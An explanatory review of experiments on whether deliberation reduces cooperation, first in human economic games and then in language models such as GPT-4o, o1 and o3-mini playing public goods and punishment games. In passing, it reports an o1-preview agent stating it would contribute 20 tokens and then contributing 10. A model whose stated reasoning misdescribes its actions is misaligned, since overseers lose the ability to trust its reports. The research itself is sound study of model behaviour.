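Gärtner and colleagues also point out that people could read "follow your emotions" as an instruction to trust their first reaction or to feel sympathy for the other player. Sympathy could increase giving without reducing deliberation, and the increase would be real rather than an attempt to please the experimenter. The hypothesis doesn't explain why these instructions should raise cooperation by 15 points when time pressure, distraction and fatigue barely change it. A hint or an appeal to sympathy explains the gap better than a difference in the amount of thinking, so it makes sense to leave these six experiments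 out when estimating the effect of deliberation.

### How small an effect could the experiments miss?

Without those six experiments, the average could be zero or slightly above it. Kvarven and colleagues calculated how many players a single experiment would need to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose that it divides *N* players equally between two conditions, and that contributions have a standard deviation of *σ* percentage points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect *δ*, that effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

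*N* = 4*σ*² × 2.8² / *δ*²

With a standard deviation of 40 points, detecting an effect of 1.8 points requires 15,486 players, and detecting an effect of 1 point requires 50,176. The largest experiment in the collection had 2,100 players.

They chose 1.8 points because it was the highest estimate in eight further analyses that left out the emotion instructions. The true effect could be larger, since the 95 per cent interval around that estimate extends to 4.18 points. An experiment could detect an effect of 4 points with about 3,100 players.

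The same arithmetic suggests that small experiments have exaggerated the effect. An experiment with 680 players, as in one of the 2012 studies, has a standard error of about 3 points, so only a difference of about 6 points or more would be significant. If the true effect is 1.8 points, any significant result in the predicted direction is at least three times the true size. The estimate from preregistered experiments therefore deserves particular attention, because the researchers recorded their plans in advance and could not choose an analysis after seeing the results. That estimate is 0.79 points. It includes the 21 laboratories, the experiment by Everett and colleagues that did find an effect, and a public goods game with 2,100 people.

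Even if the average effect is small, the effect could be larger in some experiments than in others. Across all 82 experiments, Kvarven and colleagues attributed 62 per cent of the variation in results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. When they left out the experiments that used emotion instructions, the figure fell to about 20 per cent. Their estimates imply that the true effect in the remaining experiments would usually lie between about −3 and 5 points. They see this as evidence against Rand's view that the effect depends heavily on circumstances. But they acknowledge that comparing studies cannot detect differences between individuals if every study has a similar mix of people. For example, trusting newcomers could respond strongly to time pressure in every experiment without making the experiments' averages differ.

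The methods may also have failed to change how much people deliberated. According to Capraro's review, psychologists still dispute whether tiring people with one task reduces their self-control in the next, and some analyses that correct for unpublished failures put the effect near zero. If the effect is that small, depletion experiments provide little evidence about cooperation. Capraro also doubts that a choice made after 5 to 10 seconds is intuitive, since people can begin to deliberate while reading the instructions.

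Rand argued that better compliance would reveal a larger effect. Kvarven and colleagues found no sign that time-pressure experiments with more obedient players had larger effects, but their test was too imprecise to rule out a difference of 7 points between experiments where nobody obeys and experiments where everyone does. If time pressure affected only the 76 per cent of players who followed instructions, the average effect of 0.6 points would imply an effect of 0.8 points on them. Correcting for poor compliance therefore leaves the overall average small, although poor compliance may hide an effect in some experiments.

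### Giving when the group gains nothing

In *Altruism, fast and slow*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) pooled experiments on charitable donations and on dictator games, where giving doesn't increase the total payoff. The 22 studies they covered contained 60 experiments with 12,574 people. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.070 to 0.041. If gifts vary as much as Kvarven and colleagues assume for cooperation games, the upper end of that interval is about 1.6 percentage points.

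Intuition significantly reduced giving in eight of the 60 experiments, significantly increased it in five, and had no significant effect in the other 47.

One explanation for the mixed results was that men and women have different habits because people expect more altruism from women. In *Social heuristics and social roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues pooled 22 dictator-game experiments and found that intuition increased giving among women but not men. Fromell and colleagues later analyzed more data and found that the effect was slightly negative in both sexes, though significant only among men, and that it did not differ significantly between the sexes. They also found no evidence that the amount of money at stake explained the variation.

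Fromell and colleagues then ran a test that would work even if some people's first impulses are generous and others' are selfish. People who have to overrule either kind of impulse by deliberating should use up some willpower when they choose between their own gain and someone else's. The study found no evidence that these choices depleted willpower. This is weaker evidence than the pooled result because the test assumes that willpower runs down with use, which Capraro describes as disputed.

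### When deliberation increases cooperation

Experiments in 2021 by Isler and colleagues, with 3,653 people in the United Kingdom, suggest that the effect of haste may depend on whether players give to a common pool or take from one, which could help explain why the averages are small.

In both experiments, people left less in an existing pool than they gave to a new one. The 10-second limit did not change that gap. But with the 5-second limit, hurried players left about 5.8 of their 10 tokens in the existing pool, compared with 6.4 for those who had to wait (p = 0.009). In the giving game, both groups gave about 6.6. Deliberation therefore seemed to help people hold back from taking, as the self-control account predicts, without making them give more.

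The evidence that time pressure affects the two games differently is weaker than the evidence for its effect in the taking game alone. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046) and appeared in only one of the two experiments. Other measures do suggest that the games feel different to people. They considered it less acceptable to give nothing than to take everything. They were also better at identifying what would benefit the group in the giving game (75 per cent against 60) and what would benefit themselves in the taking game (62 per cent against 44).

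Random mistakes don't seem to explain why hurried players left less in the pool. Mistakes could have this effect by pulling choices towards the middle of the range, but they should then have lowered contributions in the giving game too, and hurried players did not contribute less in that game.

Isler and colleagues think that selfish impulses and cooperative habits may cancel out when researchers average over many experiments, and that both matter less than strong reciprocity. They measured reciprocity by asking participants how much they would contribute for each average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 10 tokens. In the giving game, 63 per cent were willing to give more if others gave more, compared with 52 per cent in the taking game. Only 2 per cent in the giving game and 4 per cent in the taking game wanted to free-ride whatever the others did.

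They predicted each person's actual choice from these answers and from what that person expected the others to do. The prediction was within one token for 57 per cent of participants, and time pressure did not affect its accuracy. Even after waiting, people gave or left about two thirds of their tokens. So much deliberate cooperation is hard to explain with the social heuristics hypothesis.

However, people's expectations may partly depend on their own choices. The people Isler and colleagues classified as free-riders had said they would contribute nothing whatever others did, yet those who expected more from others contributed more. Perhaps some people choose first and then report an expectation that justifies their choice.

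The evidence does not yet show that haste generally makes people take. Fromell and colleagues compared dictator games in which players give money with versions in which they take it. Intuition favoured altruism more in the taking versions, although the difference was significant in only one of their analyses. These results may differ from those of shared-pool games because players take from another person, but nobody yet knows which features of a situation make people's first impulses selfish.

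People's ability to reason may also matter. Capraro describes an experiment by Lohse in which time pressure reduced cooperation only among people who scored well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem.

### Choosing the stag

In a stag hunt, cooperation is risky but can be in a player's own interest. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose that a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is worth 4*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the other hunter joins in, so it is better than hunting the hare only if *p* is above 75 per cent. The better choice depends on what the other player does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma.

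Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, had 185 students in Rome play four stag hunts, each with a new partner. Choosing the stag was worthwhile only if the partner's chance of cooperating was high enough, with the threshold ranging from 62.5 to 87.5 per cent across the games. Students with a 10-second limit took 8.6 seconds on average and chose the stag 62.85 per cent of the time. Those with no limit took 16.7 seconds and chose it 52.32 per cent of the time.

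Deliberation thus seems to have reduced cooperation even though cooperating could benefit the student who cooperated. Rand's 2016 analysis found no such effect for strategic cooperation. Belloc and colleagues suggest that the studies he analyzed used repeated games or had players move in turn, so one player could respond to another, whereas their own students chose simultaneously and played together only once.

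The social heuristics hypothesis can explain their result only with an extra assumption. Under the hypothesis, deliberation favours the choice with the higher payoff, but in a stag hunt, which choice that is depends on what the other player does. Belloc and colleagues therefore suppose that people usually coordinate on the better outcome in daily life and carry this habit into the laboratory. Another possible explanation is risk. Students who liked taking risks chose the stag more often, and those with more time may have thought more about the chance of ending up with nothing. The experiment is also small, and after accounting for each student making four choices, the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21 points.

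### Human experiments since 2021

Later experiments have mostly tested when and for whom intuition favours cooperation. In *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, Nava, Margoni and colleagues (2023) tested 382 people aged 12 to 79 in a public goods game. They report that a 10-second time limit raised contributions among people in their twenties and people over 60, lowered them among adolescents, and made no difference among people aged 31 to 60.

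The researchers suggest that people acquire cooperative habits as they gain social experience, which would explain why adolescents lack them. But dividing 382 people by four age groups and two time conditions creates eight groups with an average of fewer than 50 people each, and the researchers call results marginally significant up to p = 0.15 instead of the usual 0.10. When they treated age as a continuous variable, the difference between the hurried and delayed groups was not significant (p = 0.14). The age pattern still needs to be tested in a larger study.

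*A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (2022) reports that time pressure had no effect on cooperation once players met the same partner again. Cooperation was higher at the start of each new pairing and then declined, which fits the view that people start out expecting cooperation and revise that expectation when they see how their partners behave.

Time limits may also be a poor way to study very simple choices. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), players without a time limit were told to take their time and deliberate carefully, yet half of them decided whether to cooperate in 3.6 seconds or less. A 10-second limit would hardly have hurried them. The other group had a 5-second limit, which 92 per cent of players never exceeded.

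*Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* (2024) describes games in which players could cooperate, defect or punish others. Players took longest when they chose to punish, so the researchers expected time pressure to make punishment rarer. But players punished about as often with time pressure (6.3 per cent of decisions) as without it (6.5 per cent).

According to Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), cited in Horowitz and Michalaki's textbook chapter *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, time pressure is more likely to increase generosity when the situation draws attention to what other people will receive. On this view, hurried people act on whatever they notice first, which may be someone else's payoff or their own, depending on the context.

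Capraro's (2024) published meta-analysis, which grew out of the earlier review, covers cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgement. Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation, and that people's first responses are to avoid harm to themselves, to avoid harming others (especially when doing so could put themselves at risk), and to resist ending up with less than others. This is very different from the claim that people are spontaneously generous, although a habit of cooperating to avoid retaliation could fit either description.

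For one-shot dilemmas among strangers, the pooled experiments suggest that deliberation lowers cooperation, as Rand predicted, by at most about 1 or 2 percentage points on average, and they are also consistent with no effect. Larger effects in either direction may exist for particular people or situations, but so far the evidence for them comes from single experiments or from comparisons that are barely significant. In 2019, Rand recommended that researchers develop new methods that people can understand and follow, instead of repeating the existing ones.

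## Do language models cooperate less when they reason?

Experimenters can set how many reasoning steps a language model takes and read each one afterwards, whereas they can't see how much people deliberate when hurried. Li and Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University presented three such experiments on language models at a conference in November 2025. More reasoning went with less cooperation in all three, but the size of the drop varied enormously between models.

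### More reasoning in one model

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a single round of the public goods game, in which each of four players either keeps 100 points or contributes all of them to a pool that is then doubled. The prompt gives the rules but doesn't tell the model to earn as much as it can. It describes everything else, including strategy, trust and future interaction, as uncertain.

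A model's output is partly random, so Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times. Without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 runs. With five or six reasoning steps, it contributed in just under 40, a drop of about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33. Nearly all of the decline came with the first few steps.

One run with five steps went as follows:

1. Clarify the objective.
2. Analyse the consequences of cooperating.
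3. Analyse the consequences of defecting.
4. Compare the outcomes.
5. Account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest.

The first four steps don't favour either option. The group ends the round with 800 points if everyone contributes and 400 if nobody does, so a model that compared outcomes for the group would contribute. Only the last step makes self-interest the goal, and the prompt had not set that goal, so GPT-4o must have supplied it. But this outline covers a single run. Li and Shirado don't report how often GPT-4o's reasoning turned to self-interest, or how often the model contributed in runs where its reasoning did not.

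They also discarded runs in which GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of steps, much as the 2012 researchers dropped players who missed the time limit. If GPT-4o tended to contribute in the discarded runs, leaving them out would exaggerate the effect. But it only occasionally wrote the wrong number, so the discarded runs can't account for a drop from 96 to 33.

In another condition, Li and Shirado let GPT-4o answer and then gave it a second prompt, quoted in an earlier version of the paper: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered cooperation by 57.7 per cent, to about 41 runs in 100. Because GPT-4o nearly always contributed at first, almost any change of answer meant keeping the points. A model that treats a request to answer again as a sign that its first answer was wrong would show the same drop without deliberating about the game. Repeating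 the test on a model that usually keeps its points at first would help to separate this explanation from deliberation.

The second condition does help to rule out another problem, which is that the structured list GPT-4o had to fill in with its reasoning steps might itself have changed its choices. When asked to reconsider, GPT-4o answered in ordinary text, and cooperation fell by a similar amount.

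Chance can't explain either drop. If GPT-4o's true rate of contributing were 33 per cent, 100 runs would usually produce between about 24 and 42 contributions, far fewer than 96. But unlike answers from 100 different people, the runs all come from one model answering one prompt. Extra runs would measure GPT-4o's response to this prompt more precisely, but they wouldn't show how it would respond to a different prompt or how another model would behave.

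### Five model families

Li and Shirado next compared five pairs of reasoning and ordinary models, each pair from a different company. Every model read the same prompts and played each game 100 times. OpenAI's o1 took an average of 25.89 seconds to answer and GPT-4o took 1.85, which suggests o1 generated far more text before choosing.

| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
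|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 50.0 → 9.9 |

The table shows how many runs out of 100 ended in cooperation for the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, and the average gift out of 100 points for the dictator game.

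The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons. In the public goods game, the drop in the number of runs in which the model contributed ranged from 98 for Gemini to six for Claude, which still contributed in 93 runs when it reasoned. Li and Shirado report that Claude's drops in this game and the prisoner's dilemma are statistically significant (p < 0.05), but their test is only approximate when one of the two choices is so rare. An exact test gives p = 0.065 for the public goods game and p = 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma. Claude's smaller gifts in the dictator game are much clearer evidence that it was less generous when it reasoned. It still cooperated far more than the other reasoning models.

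DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without built-in reasoning, which left little room for reasoning to reduce its cooperation. It kept its points in 77 public goods games and 97 prisoner's dilemmas, so "spontaneous giving" is a poor description of its behaviour. Yet it gave away almost half its points in the dictator game, where the recipient gets only the amount given. If its choices had reflected concern for the other player, it should have given more readily in the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player receives double. Perhaps it gave almost half because an equal split is the most familiar answer to a question about dividing a sum.

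The dictator game also shows that o1 was not simply maximising its own points, since a player doing that would give nothing in every game. GPT-4o split its points equally in 99 of 100 games. o1 gave nothing in 16 games, but its average across all 100 was 42 points, so it gave an average of 50 in the other 84. Li and Shirado also found that o1 contributed somewhat more often in the public goods game when players started with more points, although a larger starting sum doesn't change which choice earns more.

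Cooperating was always Option A and keeping the points was always Option B. Language models can favour an answer because of its position in a list, and Li and Shirado recommend that future studies randomise the order. Order can't fully explain the drop in cooperation, because models in the dictator game choose a number instead of one of two options, and gifts still fell in all five pairs.

### Mixed results on punishment

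A group can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders, but punishment is itself a social dilemma, because the punisher gives something up while everyone benefits if the free-rider then cooperates more. In the two punishment games, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender. In the ultimatum game, it states the lowest offer out of 100 points that it would accept.

| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Lowest acceptable offer | Punishes a partner who gave it nothing | Punishes a player who took from another |
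|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

In all five pairs, the reasoning version was less likely to punish a partner who had given it nothing. Results in the other two games varied by company. With reasoning, the OpenAI, Google and Alibaba models were less likely to punish a player who had taken from someone else. They also accepted lower offers, although the difference was statistically significant only for Alibaba's Qwen. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models did the opposite in both games. They punished only slightly more often with reasoning, but they had already punished in 95 and 97 runs without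 it, so there was almost no room for an increase.

Self-interest explains DeepSeek-R1's behavior particularly poorly. R1 never contributed in the public goods game, yet it paid to punish in all 100 games where one stranger had taken points from another. In the ultimatum game, it also demanded more than twice as much as V3. Rejecting a low offer could benefit R1 later if the same partner might return with a better one, and the prompt left that possibility open. But it is harder to see what R1 would gain by punishing someone who had not harmed it. Li and Shirado suggest that the effect of reasoning on punishment may depend on how each company builds its models.

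### Ten rounds in a group

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play the public goods game for ten rounds to test whether keeping the points also earns more over time. They ran 100 groups of four for each possible number of o1 players, from zero to four. Each round, every player received a fresh 100 points and could see everyone's earlier choices and earnings.

The players again did not know how many rounds there would be, partly because Li and Shirado worried that models might have learned from published research how to play a repeated public goods game.

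Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These totals appear to exclude the points players received at the start of each round. Each group received 400 of these points a round, or 4,000 over ten rounds, so even a group that never cooperated would have finished with 4,000 if the totals included them.

Each contribution turns 100 points into 200, which adds 100 to the group's wealth. Four players have 40 chances between them to contribute over ten rounds, so full cooperation adds 4,000 points. The GPT-4o groups came within 2 per cent of that maximum. The o1 groups gained 740 points, which means they contributed an average of 7.4 times out of 40, or 18.5 per cent. That is close to the cooperation rate of about 20 per cent that Li and Shirado report.

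Including the 4,000 points that every group received, the GPT-4o groups finished with 7,932 points and the o1 groups with 4,740. The GPT-4o groups therefore held about two thirds more, a much smaller gap than that between 3,932 and 740, where the first figure is more than five times the second.

In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players, at least in the early rounds. To see why, suppose that every GPT-4o player contributes and every o1 player keeps its points. All four receive the same share of the pool, but the o1 players also still have their original 100 points. In one round, they would earn the following on top of those 100 points:

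| o1 players in the group | Gain for each GPT-4o player | Gain for each o1 player | Gain for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 400 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | −50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 0 |

Within any mixed group, an o1 player finishes the round 100 points ahead of a GPT-4o player. But replacing a GPT-4o player with an o1 player reduces everyone's share of the pool by 50 points. When all four players contribute, each gains 100 points. A single o1 player gains 150, and two gain 100 each. Three gain only 50 each, which is still more than their GPT-4o partner gains but less than they would gain if everyone contributed.

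Neither model was so consistent in the actual games. GPT-4o contributed about 95 per cent of the time at first and o1 about 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and less when it played with o1, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed slightly more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. In groups with two players of each model, cooperation began at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent.

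As GPT-4o contributed less, o1 had less to gain from free-riding. Li and Shirado conclude that repeated play erodes any advantage o1 players have over players in all-GPT-4o groups.

GPT-4o contributed when others did and contributed less when they didn't. This looks like strong reciprocity, but it could also be a selfish strategy, because withholding contributions from free-riders in a repeated game may persuade them to contribute later. The experiment can't show which better describes GPT-4o.

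In groups made up only of o1, cooperation stayed near 20 per cent throughout, although players could see how little everyone earned. No player could fix this alone, because a lone contributor loses 50 points in that round. The players couldn't talk to one another, punish free-riders or switch groups, so the experiment can't show whether o1 would have cooperated more with those options.

### Why might reasoning reduce giving?

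In the earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that models' first answers may be generous because companies use human feedback to train them to be considerate. Researchers developed some reasoning techniques for competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may treat social dilemmas like these games, even though everyone can gain in a social dilemma.

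The first part is plausible, although it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 so rarely cooperated. The second part fits less well with how developers usually train reasoning models, because solving a mathematics problem takes nothing from anyone else. A simpler explanation is that a model that reasons works out the payoffs, and in a social dilemma it earns more by keeping its points. The three experiments don't test either explanation, and other differences in training could account for part of the gap between o1 and GPT-4o.

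Li and Shirado also worry that people will trust a reasoning model's advice because it seems rational, and use it to justify their own free-riding. The experiments involved no people, so they provide no evidence on whether such advice would change anyone's behaviour. Li and Shirado add that less cooperation can be good, for example when people are working together to cause harm.

### The age of the models

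All the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o1 and the original version of GPT-4o. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google now offers Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026.

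DeepSeek has also changed how it offers reasoning. Its *Change Log* dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. In August 2025, the company replaced both with V3.1, a single model that can answer with or without reasoning. It has since released V4 and V4.1.

These retirements make the experiments hard to repeat exactly. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. Li and Shirado have published all their data, so other researchers can still check their analysis. Researchers can also still run Qwen3-30B, which is open-source. *CoopEval*, a more recent study, reports that current models still consistently act selfishly in social dilemmas.

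## What do reasoning models do when they can join a group that punishes free-riders?

In Li and Shirado's ten-round games, o1 players could neither punish free-riders nor switch groups. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models both options in a game adapted from an experiment on people.

### The experiment on people

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the original experiment, which Gürerk published with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in 2006. In it, 84 people played 30 rounds in sets of 12. At the start of each round, everyone chose either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group, then played a public goods game with the others in that group. Members of the sanctioning group then saw each other's contributions and could pay 1 unit to either add 1 unit to another member's earnings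 or subtract 3.

In the first round, only 36.9 per cent of people chose the sanctioning group. They earned 38.1 units on average, compared with 44.4 in the other group, largely because high contributors punished low ones heavily. But from the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders outside it. By the last round, 92.9 per cent of people had joined and were contributing 19.4 of their 20 units on average, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

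Self-interest can explain why people moved to the sanctioning group, but not why they punished others there. They would have earned the most by joining, contributing and leaving the punishing to others, yet 62.9 per cent punished someone as soon as they switched. Gürerk thinks a minority of strong reciprocators, at least 15.5 per cent of the participants, established a norm of punishing free-riders and that newcomers conformed to it.

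*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The result met all the paper's criteria for a successful replication in five laboratories and was in the same direction in the other two. Before the fifth round, average earnings across the laboratories were between 36 and 40 units in the sanctioning group and about 43 or 44 outside it. Later, they were between 43 and 50 in the sanctioning group and between 41 and 43 outside.

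### The game for language models

In the version for models, seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies each group's pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members. Every agent then receives another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group can keep these or spend them on rewards and punishments, at the same prices as in the human experiment. Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if all seven join the same group and contribute everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

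Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran five games for most models, but only one each for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high reasoning setting, because these were expensive. Agents could see their own decisions from the previous five rounds and an anonymous record of everyone else's. They couldn't talk to each other. Their labels changed every round, so they couldn't retaliate against a specific agent.

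The prompts didn't set a goal or say how many rounds there would be. But the prompt for choosing a group asked for the "best strategy", and the history showed each agent a rank, which may have made the game look like a contest. The prompts also asked every model, including the ordinary ones, to write its reasoning before its decision. GPT-4o usually kept its points after five reasoning steps in Li and Shirado's single-round game, but here it gave reasons every time and never free-rode.

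### Results by model

| Model | Games | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 59% | 83% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 98% | 77% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 98% | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
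| o3-mini, high | 1 | 12.6 | 70% | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 5 | 11.1 | 100% | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 5 | 9.3 | 43% | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.2 | 48% | 44% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 5.4 | 28% | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models are ordinary and the rest are reasoning models. Llama contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens. The reasoning models contributed an average of 9.5 tokens, about half as many as Llama, compared with 15.4 for the ordinary models.

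Llama was more cooperative than the human participants as a whole. It gave 18.7 tokens, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare with an average of 18.3 in the human experiment. That average covers only people in the sanctioning group, and those outside it gave 2.9.

The study's subtitle says that reasoning models "become free-riders", which describes o1-mini well but not o3-mini on its low and medium settings. On those settings, o3-mini gave about half its tokens and almost never gave five or fewer. Its average contribution rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 on low to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because the model stays the same, and its result is the opposite of the main one. The evidence is weak, though, because the high setting has only one game and also produced the most free-riding of the three.

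Contributing more didn't always mean earning more. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, and a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. Each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the agent punished. The average payoff should therefore be

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens spent per agent)

GPT-4o hardly punished and earned 48.1 tokens, almost exactly what the formula gives without punishment. Llama would have earned 51.2 without punishment but earned 46.8. On its high setting, o3-mini would have earned 47.5 without punishment but earned only 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. That 10.5-token gap implies that each agent spent about 2.6 punishment tokens per round on average, and this punishment destroyed more tokens than the contributions had created.

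### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative", starting with moderate contributions and settling at higher ones. GPT-4o-mini is a partial exception because it chose the sanction-free group 41 per cent of the time, but it never free-rode, so it didn't need the threat of punishment to contribute.

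o1-mini was "increasingly defecting". One of its agents joined the sanctioning group in the first round, contributed 10 tokens and, after others had punished it, reported a payoff of −10.71. It moved to the sanction-free group in the second round, explaining that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", and it was still free-riding in round 10. An agent that contributes 10 tokens has at least 32 before the sanctions, so if −10.71 was its total for the round, giving and receiving sanctions must have taken at least 43 tokens off it. The agent also wrote that others had contributed around 10 tokens, so this punishment doesn't seem to have been aimed at free-riding.

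On its low and medium settings, o3-mini showed "no change". One agent on the medium setting contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. It chose that amount as a compromise in the first round and later justified it on the grounds that everyone else was giving the same. When everyone gives 10, each agent earns 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than if everyone contributed fully. The agent never tried giving more to see whether others would follow.

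o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting were "unstable". One o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group in round 4 for a certain 40 tokens, later went back, and earned 66 in round 9 with the help of other agents' rewards. It then left again. With only one game for each of these models, nobody can tell whether another game would look the same.

### The reasons agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into 15 kinds, which they grouped into four families. A statement could fall under several kinds. An agent makes an equilibrium argument, for example, when it reasons that a self-interested player should give nothing, given what the others are likely to do. It makes a control argument when it reasons that a choice will help it influence the game or the other players.

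The table shows how often each type of reason appeared when agents decided how much to contribute. It leaves out figures published without a confidence interval, because many of them repeat the same number for different patterns.

| Reason for the contribution | Increasingly cooperative | Increasingly defecting | No change | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any economic reason, including payoff maximisation | 86% | 92% | 41% | 79% |
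| Equilibrium argument | 4% | 36% | 12% | – |
| Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28% | – | 20% |
| Encouraging cooperation | 92% | 28% | 72% | 40% |
| Any reason about avoiding risk or complexity | 26% | 6% | 68% | 68% |
| Any reason about control or strategy | 24% | 13% | 30% | 5% |

The reasons given for choosing a group also differed widely. Control was a reason 68.5 per cent of the time for the cooperative models, compared with 30.1 per cent for o1-mini. Avoiding risk was a more common reason for o1-mini (36.7 per cent against 5.8), as was avoiding complexity (27.3 against 0.4).

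Economic reasons appeared almost as often in the cooperative models' responses as in o1-mini's, so attention to earnings alone doesn't explain why they behaved differently. A Llama agent's stated reason for contributing everything was that this would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. In a single round, that is a mistake, because each token contributed in a group of seven returns only 0.23 to the contributor. The agent also cited the rewards it might earn, which could make contributing worthwhile, but some of Llama's generosity may come from the same kind of confusion that makes hurried people look generous.

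These reasons are weak evidence of why the models behaved differently. The researchers grouped the models by what they did, and an agent that contributes nothing will naturally justify contributing nothing. The prompt also asked for these short justifications, which reasoning models write after a separate chain of thought. One o1-preview agent wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

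### Would a selfish agent join and contribute?

Sanctions can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets 4.6 of them back, so free-riding saves it 15.4. But if each of the other six members spends just one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than it saved.

Spending one token to punish a free-rider can also benefit the punisher. If the free-rider responds by contributing 20 tokens in each later round, every other member receives 4.6 more tokens per round. A far-sighted selfish agent might therefore join the sanctioning group and contribute if it expected others to punish free-riders. Over 15 rounds, it would earn 780 tokens if everyone cooperated fully, compared with 600 if nobody contributed. o1-mini's agents earned 597 on average, and GPT-4o's earned 721.

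Each o1-mini agent may still have calculated well, since sensible individual choices can leave everyone poorer in a social dilemma. The agent that received heavy punishment in round 1 had a good reason to leave, and it couldn't make the others cooperate by itself. But one round was very little evidence, since people also lost by joining at first and began to gain only after about five rounds.

An agent could, however, escape a group of free-riders without anyone's help by moving to an empty group. Under the payoff formula in the prompt, an agent alone in a group gets back its whole pool. If it contributed 20 of its 40 tokens, it would receive 32 and finish with 52 instead of 40. An o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14. Lo Iacono and colleagues explain that the human experiment ruled out this strategy by giving anyone alone in a group 40 units and no decision to make. The models' prompts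 don't include this exception. So if all seven agents were free-riding together, even a selfish agent that thought only one round ahead should have moved to the empty group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report how often o1-mini's agents had this chance.

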